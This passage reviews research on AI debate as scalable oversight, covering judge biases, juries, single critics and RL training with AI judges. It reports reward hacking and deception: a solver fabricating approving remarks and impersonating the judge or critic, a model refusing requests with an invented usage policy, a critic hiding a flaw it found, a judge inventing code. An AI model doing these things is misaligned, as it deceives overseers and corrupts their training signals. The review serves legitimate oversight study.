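The two middle rows are the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. In those rows, debate seems to have helped slightly or not at all. Debate made no significant difference on questions with images.

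Before they settled on hidden stories, Khan and colleagues tried debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. On nine of ten question sets, GPT-4 was less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone. Watching GPT-4 debate did not make Claude 2 more accurate. They concluded that a judge who has the same information can work out the answer alone and ignore the debate. A judge who cannot see the story has to use what the debaters provide. Using a different design, Elasky and colleagues later got better results with a judge who sees the problem and the proposed answer.

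Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly even though it could see the whole question. In 11 of the 12 logic problems, the judge reasoned incorrectly, and the losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw. Finding an error helps little if the judge can't tell that the objection is sound. An objection to a fabricated citation is much easier to judge, because anyone with the right database can confirm it. One of the other 12 debates, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, depended on a fact that the judge could not settle without verified outside information, which nobody in the debate could supply.

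The judges in the hidden-story tests also had little reason to distrust the debate, since they began with almost no opinion. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates and consultancies, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instead measures what judges believe before the debate begins.

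## AI debates before judges who already hold a belief

Schwartz continued to believe *Varghese* was a real case even after Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find it. Judges in the hidden-story experiments knew nothing about the story, so they had no prior belief to give up. But a person supervising an AI system usually has an opinion about the subject, or at least about how reliable the system is.

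### Little-known technologies

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested judges who held prior beliefs. They chose ten technologies that most people know little about and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. They also wrote a true and a false general belief about each technology, to make one statement or the other seem more likely. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably accept the false statement that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

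Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. They did not know what the judge believed. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterward. The study collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. About half of the people started with the false general belief.

People who judged a debate alone improved from 41.3% right to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. People who heard a single consultant went from 51.25% to 48.75%, although they became more confident. The percentages imply that 92 people judged the debates, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterward. Guessing would give about 46, so the final score is not clearly better than chance. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, before either had read any arguments, so part of its gain may come from having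 started low by chance.

The most confident judges were right more often than judges overall. Among people who had read a debate, alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% chose the true statement. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% did. A supervisor who accepted only these verdicts would make fewer mistakes but would have to settle almost three quarters of the questions some other way.

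Model judges gave mixed results. The table shows six models that judged debates without any instruction about what to believe.

| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

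Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could not help them much.

To imitate mistaken judges, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold the false general belief. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

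Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. That would explain why model judges gained so much more from debates about a hidden story. A failed search for a court decision is also new information, so an opponent who reports one may have an easier task than these debaters, who had to change judges' minds about general facts. No expert had checked the statements that the researchers counted as true.

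### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already disagreed. They recruited 68 judges from a survey of 650 people. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Copies of GPT-4o debated 121 claims, including one that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Experts had checked the claims against scientific articles. The judges could question the debaters in each of three rounds.

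| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gap was wider for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

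The two groups were about equally accurate before they read anything, so a judge's general view of the pandemic did little to predict whether they would believe a particular false claim. The judges' confidence in their first answers is more informative. Judges who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one in 61.5% of debates when they had little confidence in their answer, but in 33.3% when they were confident. Exposing a falsehood therefore seems to change the verdict less often when the judge firmly believes it.

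Selection and practice may also have increased debate's lead over consultancy. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the same people to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. This doesn't explain why the judges improved from before each debate to after it.

Both sides cited web pages, and whether anyone checked those pages matters for detecting fabrication. The researchers collected up to 15 search results for each claim, including misinformation sites so that the side defending the falsehood would have something to cite. Because search results contain only short extracts, GPT-4o expanded them into longer texts. The researchers say they took care to reflect the originals, but GPT-4o may have written some of what a debater attributed to a web page.

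The judges could not open the sources, and Rahman and colleagues do not describe any check that the pages supported the debaters' statements. Instructions for some model judges defined evidence as "verified" if it came with a highlighted passage and a web address. *Varghese* would have met a similar standard because it had a name, a citation and quotable text. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, "verified" meant that a program had found the same words in the story.

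The debaters may not have done much checking either. Two models classified the arguments, and both labeled debaters as offering conflicting evidence on 67% of claims but as pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies on only 7% to 8%. The study shows that hearing both sides helped judges weigh unchecked sources, but it doesn't show that debaters exposed false ones.

### Checking a model that is usually right

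A judge who knows nothing about the subject may still be inclined to believe one side because an AI system with a good record has already given its answer. Recchia and colleagues studied this in two experiments. They told people that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose questions on which it was right 75% of the time. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

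In one experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of an early ChatGPT model. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which resembles a one-round debate. They answered 73% correctly, compared with 69% for those who only conversed with the model. The difference was not significant, and neither group beat the model's own accuracy of 75%.

The arguments did make people less deferential to the model. Someone who started at 50–50 and changed their mind by the average amount would have ended about 83% sure of the model's answer after conversation alone, and about 74% sure after also reading both arguments. People who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating, but it agrees with Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate helps a judge notice when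 a model has chosen the wrong answer.

Some people caught the model's errors without reading both arguments, usually by questioning it until it contradicted itself. This method would not expose a model that repeated the same falsehood every time.

The other experiment is direct evidence that a lone human checker can fail. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. The freelancers had no side to defend, and some were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Half of the freelancers received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. On average, they were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, which was no better than if they had accepted every answer.

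After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when the answers were wrong and a bonus was at stake. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A checker who confirms a few of the many claims in a long answer may come to trust its conclusion too.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also scored 73% on average, but their results varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 freelancers, and two did worse than almost all of them. Ten people are too few to show that hiding the model's answer improves checking, but seeing it seems to have pulled the freelancers' scores towards the model's accuracy.

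Looking up a citation is easier than answering these questions, which the researchers had reworded so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the text. But belief can still affect how a checker interprets a failed search. When Schwartz couldn't find *Varghese*, he supposed it was unpublished. A clerk who doesn't know who filed the brief has less reason to make that assumption.

The same bias can affect a debate before it begins. If the judge knows or can guess which answer the system gave, the system has already acted as a consultant, an effect Recchia and colleagues call "implicit consultancy". They think the ideal judge has no prior opinion and does not know which side the system favours. That is hard to arrange when the question is whether the system itself is safe, because everyone knows which answer it will give.

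### Judge hacking

So far the judge's beliefs have caused errors that nobody deliberately exploited. A debater trained to win may find and exploit such errors. Researchers call this judge hacking, and it is one way a model can learn reward hacking during training.

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debate is vulnerable whenever the judge makes systematic errors. Debaters choose what to argue about, so they can steer the debate towards the judge's blind spots. A judge who is almost always right on ordinary questions may be wrong much more often in debates.

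Suppose a judge misjudges 2% of the points that could come up, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any one of 50 points. If the errors fall independently, the chance that the judge misjudges at least one of them is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The debater still has to know which point it is, and the honest side will try to move the debate to other points. But the example shows why a low average error rate is little reassurance when an opponent can choose the questions.

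The Alignment Forum post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also assumes that people are wrong on a small share of questions and that nobody knows which. It considers a debate in which one side defends a claim and the other attacks it, and lets the attacker tamper with some of the human judgments. If the defender of a true claim can still win, the procedure should also work when the judge makes a similar number of errors without any tampering.

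An experiment on people suggests that debaters can sway judges by exploiting known biases, without having to find rare blind spots. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias. Some versions gave a misleading impression early, and others used logical fallacies, technical jargon or extra length. They did this equally often for the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect.

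Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, although the evidence in the story was the same. None of the four techniques had a significant effect when the researchers tested it separately, so it is unclear which of them worked.

The experiment probably overstates the danger in a real debate. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges and moved none the other way. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the new jargon or fallacies, as a live opponent could have. The result shows that debaters can exploit weaknesses in human judges, but the experiment did not test whether an opponent can correct for them. The debaters also had instructions not to invent facts, so the judges faced slanted presentation rather than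 fabrication.

### Juries

As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposes juries, in which several people judge the same debate. A debater who has found one juror's blind spot may not fool the others. If three jurors each misjudge 2% of points independently, a majority is wrong on about 0.12% of points. For a dishonest debater with 50 points to choose from, the chance that at least one will succeed falls from 64% with one juror to about 6% with three.

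If all three jurors have the same blind spots, however, the figure remains at 64%. Voudouris warns that voting can even make a shared bias worse. When each juror has a 60% chance of being wrong on a question, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%.

Carro and colleagues tested group voting most directly, by combining the verdicts of people who read debates. The group votes were right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% afterward. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The post-debate scores were the study's best for human judges, but the gains came mainly from the debates. Individually, these judges were right 61.3% of the time after debate, so an ordinary vote added about one point and a weighted vote about four.

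Discussion among the jurors did not improve their accuracy. In groups of two to four people with a neutral coordinator, 63.0% of jurors were right after reading the debate and 62.2% were right after discussing it.

The researchers gave most members the true general belief in half the panels of models and the false one in the other half. If every model had kept its assigned belief, a majority vote would have been right half the time, whatever the panel's size. After debate, the vote was right close to half the time, at 53.8% for three judges and 56.3% for seven. These figures mainly reflect how rarely debate changed the models' assigned beliefs, so they are a poor test of voting.

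The discussions between models are more informative because they show what happens when judges disagree. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief gave up the wrong one 17.7% of the time. When the rules required agreement, the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

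Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of identical models fell slightly. This supports Voudouris's view that juries need members who make different mistakes. But the judges in the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from the models alone. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels.

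Different models can make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models judge whether an answer is correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (89.55%), because the strongest judges shared most of their errors. When the judges debated, no group did better than its strongest member.

Discussion can also hide disagreements that a supervisor could use to decide which verdicts to recheck. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models first decided independently whether a piece of code was correct. Each then read the other six models' verdicts, with short extracts of their reasoning, and decided again. The disagreement disappeared after a single round. A supervisor should therefore record each model's verdict before the models see one another's.

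## One independent critique compared with a full debate

Discussion among the judges of a debate rarely improved their verdicts. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported much the same about the exchange between the debaters. Their comparison of a full debate with a single critique of the same answer is probably the closest AI test of debate against one careful checker.

### Early AI critics

AI critics began as assistants to people checking AI output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave reviewers model-written criticisms. The reviewers reported more flaws, both minor and serious, in about the same time. They edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they took from the model, so either the criticisms were good or the reviewers accepted them too readily.

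McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested reviewers on code with deliberately inserted errors. CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize code, and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the errors than paid human reviewers did. The human reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on each task but sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge. In both studies, the critics could also invent problems. A critic that objected to everything would catch every error, so a high catch rate means little without a count of false objections.

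### Letting the model choose its answer

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that debate should have to outperform consultancy in which the model chooses its own answer, as well as the usual version, which assigns it a false answer half the time. Suppose a model has been trained to be as convincing as possible and can predict how convincing its best case for each answer would be. If it aims to convince the judge, it will choose the right answer whenever the case for that answer is more convincing, even if it would rather deceive. Random assignment loses this advantage because the model sometimes has to argue for the wrong answer anyway.

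One commenter objected that nothing guarantees *c*₁ > *c*₂ when the judge hears only one side. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that √3 is rational, and on another day an equally plausible proof that it is irrational. A debate would show the judge both proofs together. Another commenter thought open consultancy was a good baseline, but only for an equally open debate.

Elasky and colleagues used open versions of both consultancy and debate. In both, the proposer defends its own solution, so it never has to argue for an assigned falsehood. Debate adds a critic, who may agree or disagree with that solution. The two procedures therefore differ only in whether there is a critic.

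### Five pairs of models

The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A program is right if it passes hidden tests, and a grid is right if every cell matches the answer. The judge sees the problem and the whole solution, so only the answer key is hidden from the judge.

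In each pair, the stronger model plays both proposer and critic, and the weaker model judges. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic reviews it and says whether it agrees. Both then speak in two more rounds, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. There are also two shorter versions. In one, the judge sees only the solution, and in the other, the judge also sees the critic's first statement.

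Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 score for identifying right solutions and its F1 score for identifying wrong ones. Both scores use the same F1 formula as for citation checkers. If 60 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 60%, but its F1 is 75% for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 37.5%.

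| Debater and judge | Tasks | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
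| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. The larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own tests, and the judge sometimes invented bugs in correct programs. Removing those instructions improved the consultancy results and barely changed the debate results, so 7.3 points is the safer estimate.

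Most of debate's benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. On the 120 puzzles, the Gemini judge accepted 22 wrong solutions after consultancy and 10 after debate, and the Opus judge accepted 33 and 22, respectively. For the larger Qwen pair's judge, accepted wrong solutions fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all solutions. None of the three judges became noticeably more likely to reject right solutions. The Opus pair had the largest gain, but its judge still accepted nearly half of the wrong solutions after debate.

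One objection to *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post that Elasky and colleagues updated in June 2026, was that macro-F1 might favour debate just because consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often. They replied by reporting ordinary accuracy, which rose by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 points for the three pairs that benefited and by about one point or less for the other two, so the choice of score doesn't explain the result.

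### When the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues concluded that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of treating it as testimony to summarize. The next table gives macro-F1 for each version of the procedure. The last column, derived from the critics' published error rates, gives the score the critic's own verdict would have received without a judge.

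| Debater | Judge with solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate | Critic's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 77% | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 62% | 76% | 77% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 66% | 69% | 85% | 83% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 79% | 78% | 77% | 79% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 73% | 74% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

In the first three rows, the critic was 12 to 20 points better than the judge working alone, and the judge ended up about as good as the critic. In the last two rows, the critic could add little or nothing. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone doesn't make a critic useful.

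In the last column, a strong model that reviewed the solution once, with no opponent, did about as well on these tasks as the judge did after a full debate. But a supervisor can't simply adopt that model's verdicts. Scalable oversight is meant for cases where the stronger model may be mistaken or dishonest, so the judge is also there to catch its errors.

It isn't clear that the judges did much of this. In the June update, Elasky and colleagues wrote that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's ability, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping". In programming debates with the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics tend to make their mistakes on harder problems.

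The critic helps less when the judge is stronger. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written the critiques, debate stayed at about 84%, but consultancy rose from 69% to about 80%. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. When they also used the simpler instructions, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

For the second condition, Claude Opus reviewed transcripts and recorded whether judges had done their own checking before reaching a correct verdict. The three judges that benefited had checked for themselves in 78–100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases after consultancy, 31% after debate and 16% after a single critique. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figures were 67%, 53% and 25%. The critic's presence seems to have made the weaker judges check less, just as seeing a partner's marks made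 Cymek's second inspectors check less.

No person checked Claude's labels. Both conditions held for the same three pairs and failed for the other two, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more, or whether either would be enough alone. With only five pairs, some other difference between strong and weak models could explain the split.

### Two transcripts

One success involves a contest problem about trees, networks in which every point except the first hangs from another. Each point has a branch made up of itself and everything below it. The program must build a tree of *n* points whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, or 5 for three points, but the proposed program rejected only totals below *n*. If asked for three points and a total of 3, it would build a tree with a total of 5.

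A judge that saw only the solution reran the examples in the problem statement, added one trivial case and accepted the program. After the debate, the judge worked out the true minimum, devised the test with three points and correctly rejected the program, which failed six of its ten hidden tests.

Elasky and colleagues present this as a critic supplying a check that the judge then carried out, but in the full log the critic had agreed with the wrong solution. In its visible reasoning before a speech, the critic found the flaw and recalled an instruction not to change its position. It then told the judge that the solution was correct. The judge seems to have taken the flaw from the reasoning and ignored the speech. If the judge had seen only the speeches, both models would have been telling it that a faulty program was correct.

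In one failure from the gpt-oss pair, the critic correctly rejected a program that prints 4 instead of 1 when the input is 0. The critic misreported the output as 0 but identified an input on which the program fails. The judge answered with a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for that input, which does not exist in the program. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

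That table is a fabrication because it relies on a line of code that isn't in the program. Anyone could have exposed it by reading or running the program, just as a search could expose *Varghese*. Here the opponent checked and found the error, but the judge invented evidence to dismiss it.

### Objections that critics invented

The critics' error rates can be converted into recall and precision, treating each disagreement as a flag on a wrong solution.

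| Critic | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 78% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 49% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, programming | 73% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B, programming | 47% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 63% | 67% |

Most critics erred by approving wrong solutions, usually because they adopted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the solution only against that framing. False objections were rare on the puzzles and more common in programming. Elasky and colleagues suggest that an invented rule is hard to defend against several worked examples, while an invented account of what a program does can fool a judge that doesn't run the program.

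Critics repeated a few false objections even after the proposer directly corrected them. An Opus critic worked out the right rule for a puzzle but claimed that the proposer's grid contained a 7 where it had a 6. The proposer quoted the row, and the critic repeated the claim. A Qwen critic skipped a step when tracing a correct program, then repeated the faulty trace after the proposer named the missing step.

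### What the rebuttals added

Removing the rebuttals did not measurably change the judges' scores. For the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge reached the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate on 94–99% of tasks, so the critic's first statement supplied almost all of the benefit. The researchers estimate that one critique and a verdict cost between a quarter and a half as much as a full debate for these pairs, excluding the cost of the original solution.

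Rebuttals moved 104 of the smallest Qwen judge's verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but its error rate hardly changed. Speeches by the proposer alone (consultancy) had a clearer effect, making a judge more willing to accept a solution whether it is right or wrong. On the puzzles, the Opus judge wrongly rejected 21.0% of all solutions when it saw them without any argument and 2.5% after consultancy, but the share it wrongly accepted rose from 16.0% to 27.7%.

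The rules of the debate may have made rebuttals less useful. Neither side could change its position, so a critic that found an error in its own argument had to keep defending it. Lawyers can withdraw a claim, although Mata's lawyers and Bonar didn't do so promptly.

In those two lawsuits, most of the detection also came from the first objection, and the replies to it contained no real evidence that the cited cases existed. The later exchanges helped establish who had known what, which matters for punishment but has no equivalent in a test of whether a program works.

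### What kind of comparison this is

A commenter on the June update said the procedure sounded more like "a scaffolded grader", a judge with some extra help, than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate is not adversarial. The instructions told the critic that it would lose if it disagreed with a solution the judge found correct, so it had no reason to attack everything. The critic was closer to a neutral checker than to Avianca's lawyers. The experiment is therefore good evidence for adding a capable independent reviewer, but weak evidence about whether a reviewer who gains from exposing errors would find more of them.

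The choice of comparison also affects how large the benefit looks. The June update added contest mathematics and reported gains from debate over consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. One of the five was gpt-oss on mathematics, where the judge scored 75.0% with the solution alone, 68.2% after consultancy and 74.6% after debate. The proposer's self-defence had misled the judge, and debate only returned accuracy to about its level with the solution alone.

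All of these tasks have definite answers, and the results depend on a reliable answer key. In an earlier experiment with another set of programming problems, judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong solutions after debate, compared with 30% when they saw the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues blamed ambiguous problems and faulty tests, which can mark a correct program as wrong and so count the judge's approval as an error. Their automated review found flaws in 646 of the 1,140 problems. They hope debate will eventually be useful for tasks such as planning research, which have no answer key that could reveal such a mistake.

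The experiments also did not involve training any models. A critique that helps a judge today might stop helping once a proposer has learned through training what the judge tends to overlook.

### Choosing among many solutions

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by Gould, Martin and colleagues, uses a setup closer to training. It also uses a true adversary, since the critic's instructions forbid it to concede. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the chance that each solution was right. The researchers then calculated how often the highest-scoring solution, out of as many as 20, was right. Choosing the highest score imitates training, which also favours answers the judge rates highly.

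Suppose the judge scores a polished wrong solution 0.9 and a clumsy right one 0.7, so the wrong one wins. If critiques lower the scores to 0.3 and 0.6, the right one wins, even though the judge is now less confident in it. A critic can therefore improve the choice of solutions without making every score more accurate.

On programming problems, choosing from more solutions without a critic increased the judge's approval but produced fewer right answers. Adding one round of criticism removed this effect on programming and reduced it on mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. A rebuttal from the proposer further raised accuracy on programming and on an older set of ARC puzzles, but lowered it on the proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think instead did not match these gains on programming and puzzles, but worked better than debate on the proofs.

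The gains from rebuttals seem to conflict with the results from Elasky and colleagues. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions, picked because Sonnet usually failed them, and the judge had to answer with a single word. A judge that can't reason might need the proposer's reply more. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge but not a standard one. But when Gould and colleagues let their judge reason about the programming problems, the results with critics and rebuttals changed little, so the judge's inability to reason can't fully explain the conflict.

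Making the critic more hostile, by selecting the most damaging of ten critiques, gave about the same accuracy as using an ordinary critique, though the experiment was too small to detect modest gains. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped considerably, while favouring the harshest critiques helped little except on programming problems with rebuttals. Several independent critiques of a solution may therefore be more useful than a single hostile one.

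One of the critiques that worked best contains a false figure. The problem was to find the average number of moves a marker needs to visit every point when it moves at random between neighbouring points. The critic tested the program's formula on a centre with two points attached. The formula gives 6, and the critic claimed the right answer was 4. It is 5, because the marker needs one move to reach the first point, one to return and an average of three more to reach the second. The critic was still right that the program was wrong, and the judge gave the program no chance of being right. Another critic, whose critique was weaker, tried the same case, calculated 6 and decided that the formula matched by accident. Both critics miscalculated the answer, but the judge trusted the second much less and gave the program a 59% chance of being right.

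## Training a model through debate: fewer accepted errors, new false objections

Elasky and colleagues warn that training a model on better verdicts doesn't guarantee a better model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. If the rewards come from a judge that never changes, the model learns to give the answers that judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong. An error that rarely comes up when the judge is tested can become the model's usual answer.

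### A judge with no opponent to help it

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this on school mathematics. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered problems and judged its own answers, and training rewarded the answers it accepted. Zhou kept the model from reasoning before it answered so that it would make many mistakes. During training, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded right answers instead of accepted ones, this inflation disappeared.

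A panel of models from three developers, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, compared with 71.9% when it recalculated with the answer in view but made no such commitment. Committing first resembles the approach of people in Recchia and colleagues' study who researched questions without seeing the AI's answer. But the judge could solve about 93% of these problems itself, and a supervisor weaker than the system it oversees often can't do that.

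A judge without an opponent can also reward fabrication. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained against an AI judge learned to refuse requests and justify this with a usage policy it had invented. A stronger judge not used in the training also scored these replies highly. Anyone with the real policy could have exposed the invention by looking it up.

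### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) tests whether an opponent can prevent this. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. The tasks were math competition problems. The researchers withheld the correct answers from debate training and used them only to measure the results.

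The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems and did not change during training. The model being trained was a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. It started slightly below the judge's level and soon passed it, just as a new system might become more capable than the older one supervising it.

In each debate, the model first acts as the solver and writes a solution. The same model, with different instructions, then acts as the critic and writes a short objection. The judge reads the problem, solution and objection, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times, and the solver's reward *r* is the share of verdicts in its favour. The critic receives 1 − *r*. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training then adjusts the model to do better in both roles.

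For comparison, the researchers trained the solver with the judge but no critic. They also trained it with a program that checked each answer against the known correct one, which gives a rough upper limit on performance.

Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. In one example from late in training, letters 1 to 9 arrive in order and go on top of a pile, and a secretary types from the top. She has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first, which gives 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or may type it after some of the others, so there are 704.

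The solver padded this wrong answer with approving remarks from the other participants, including "Bob can't find flaws". Bob is the researchers' name for the critic, and no critic took part, so the remark was fabricated. The judge's instructions stated that Bob was absent, so it could have noticed the fabrication, but it accepted the answer without mentioning the remark. About 90% of solutions impersonated the judge or the critic when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

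### Measuring whether the judge can still tell right from wrong

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts have no connection with the truth:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number of correct solutions it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, and *TN* is the number of wrong solutions it rejects. The table uses invented numbers for 100 solutions, of which 75 are correct.

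| State of the judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Misled by the solver | 74 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Misled by the critic | 30 of 75 | 2 of 25 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

A developer who saw only the rewards would mistake the second row for progress. The MCC falls in both the second and third rows, so a developer who tracked it would also notice a critic that persuades the judge to abandon right answers.

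In the real experiment, the MCC declined steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one. The solver did not develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
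| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers:

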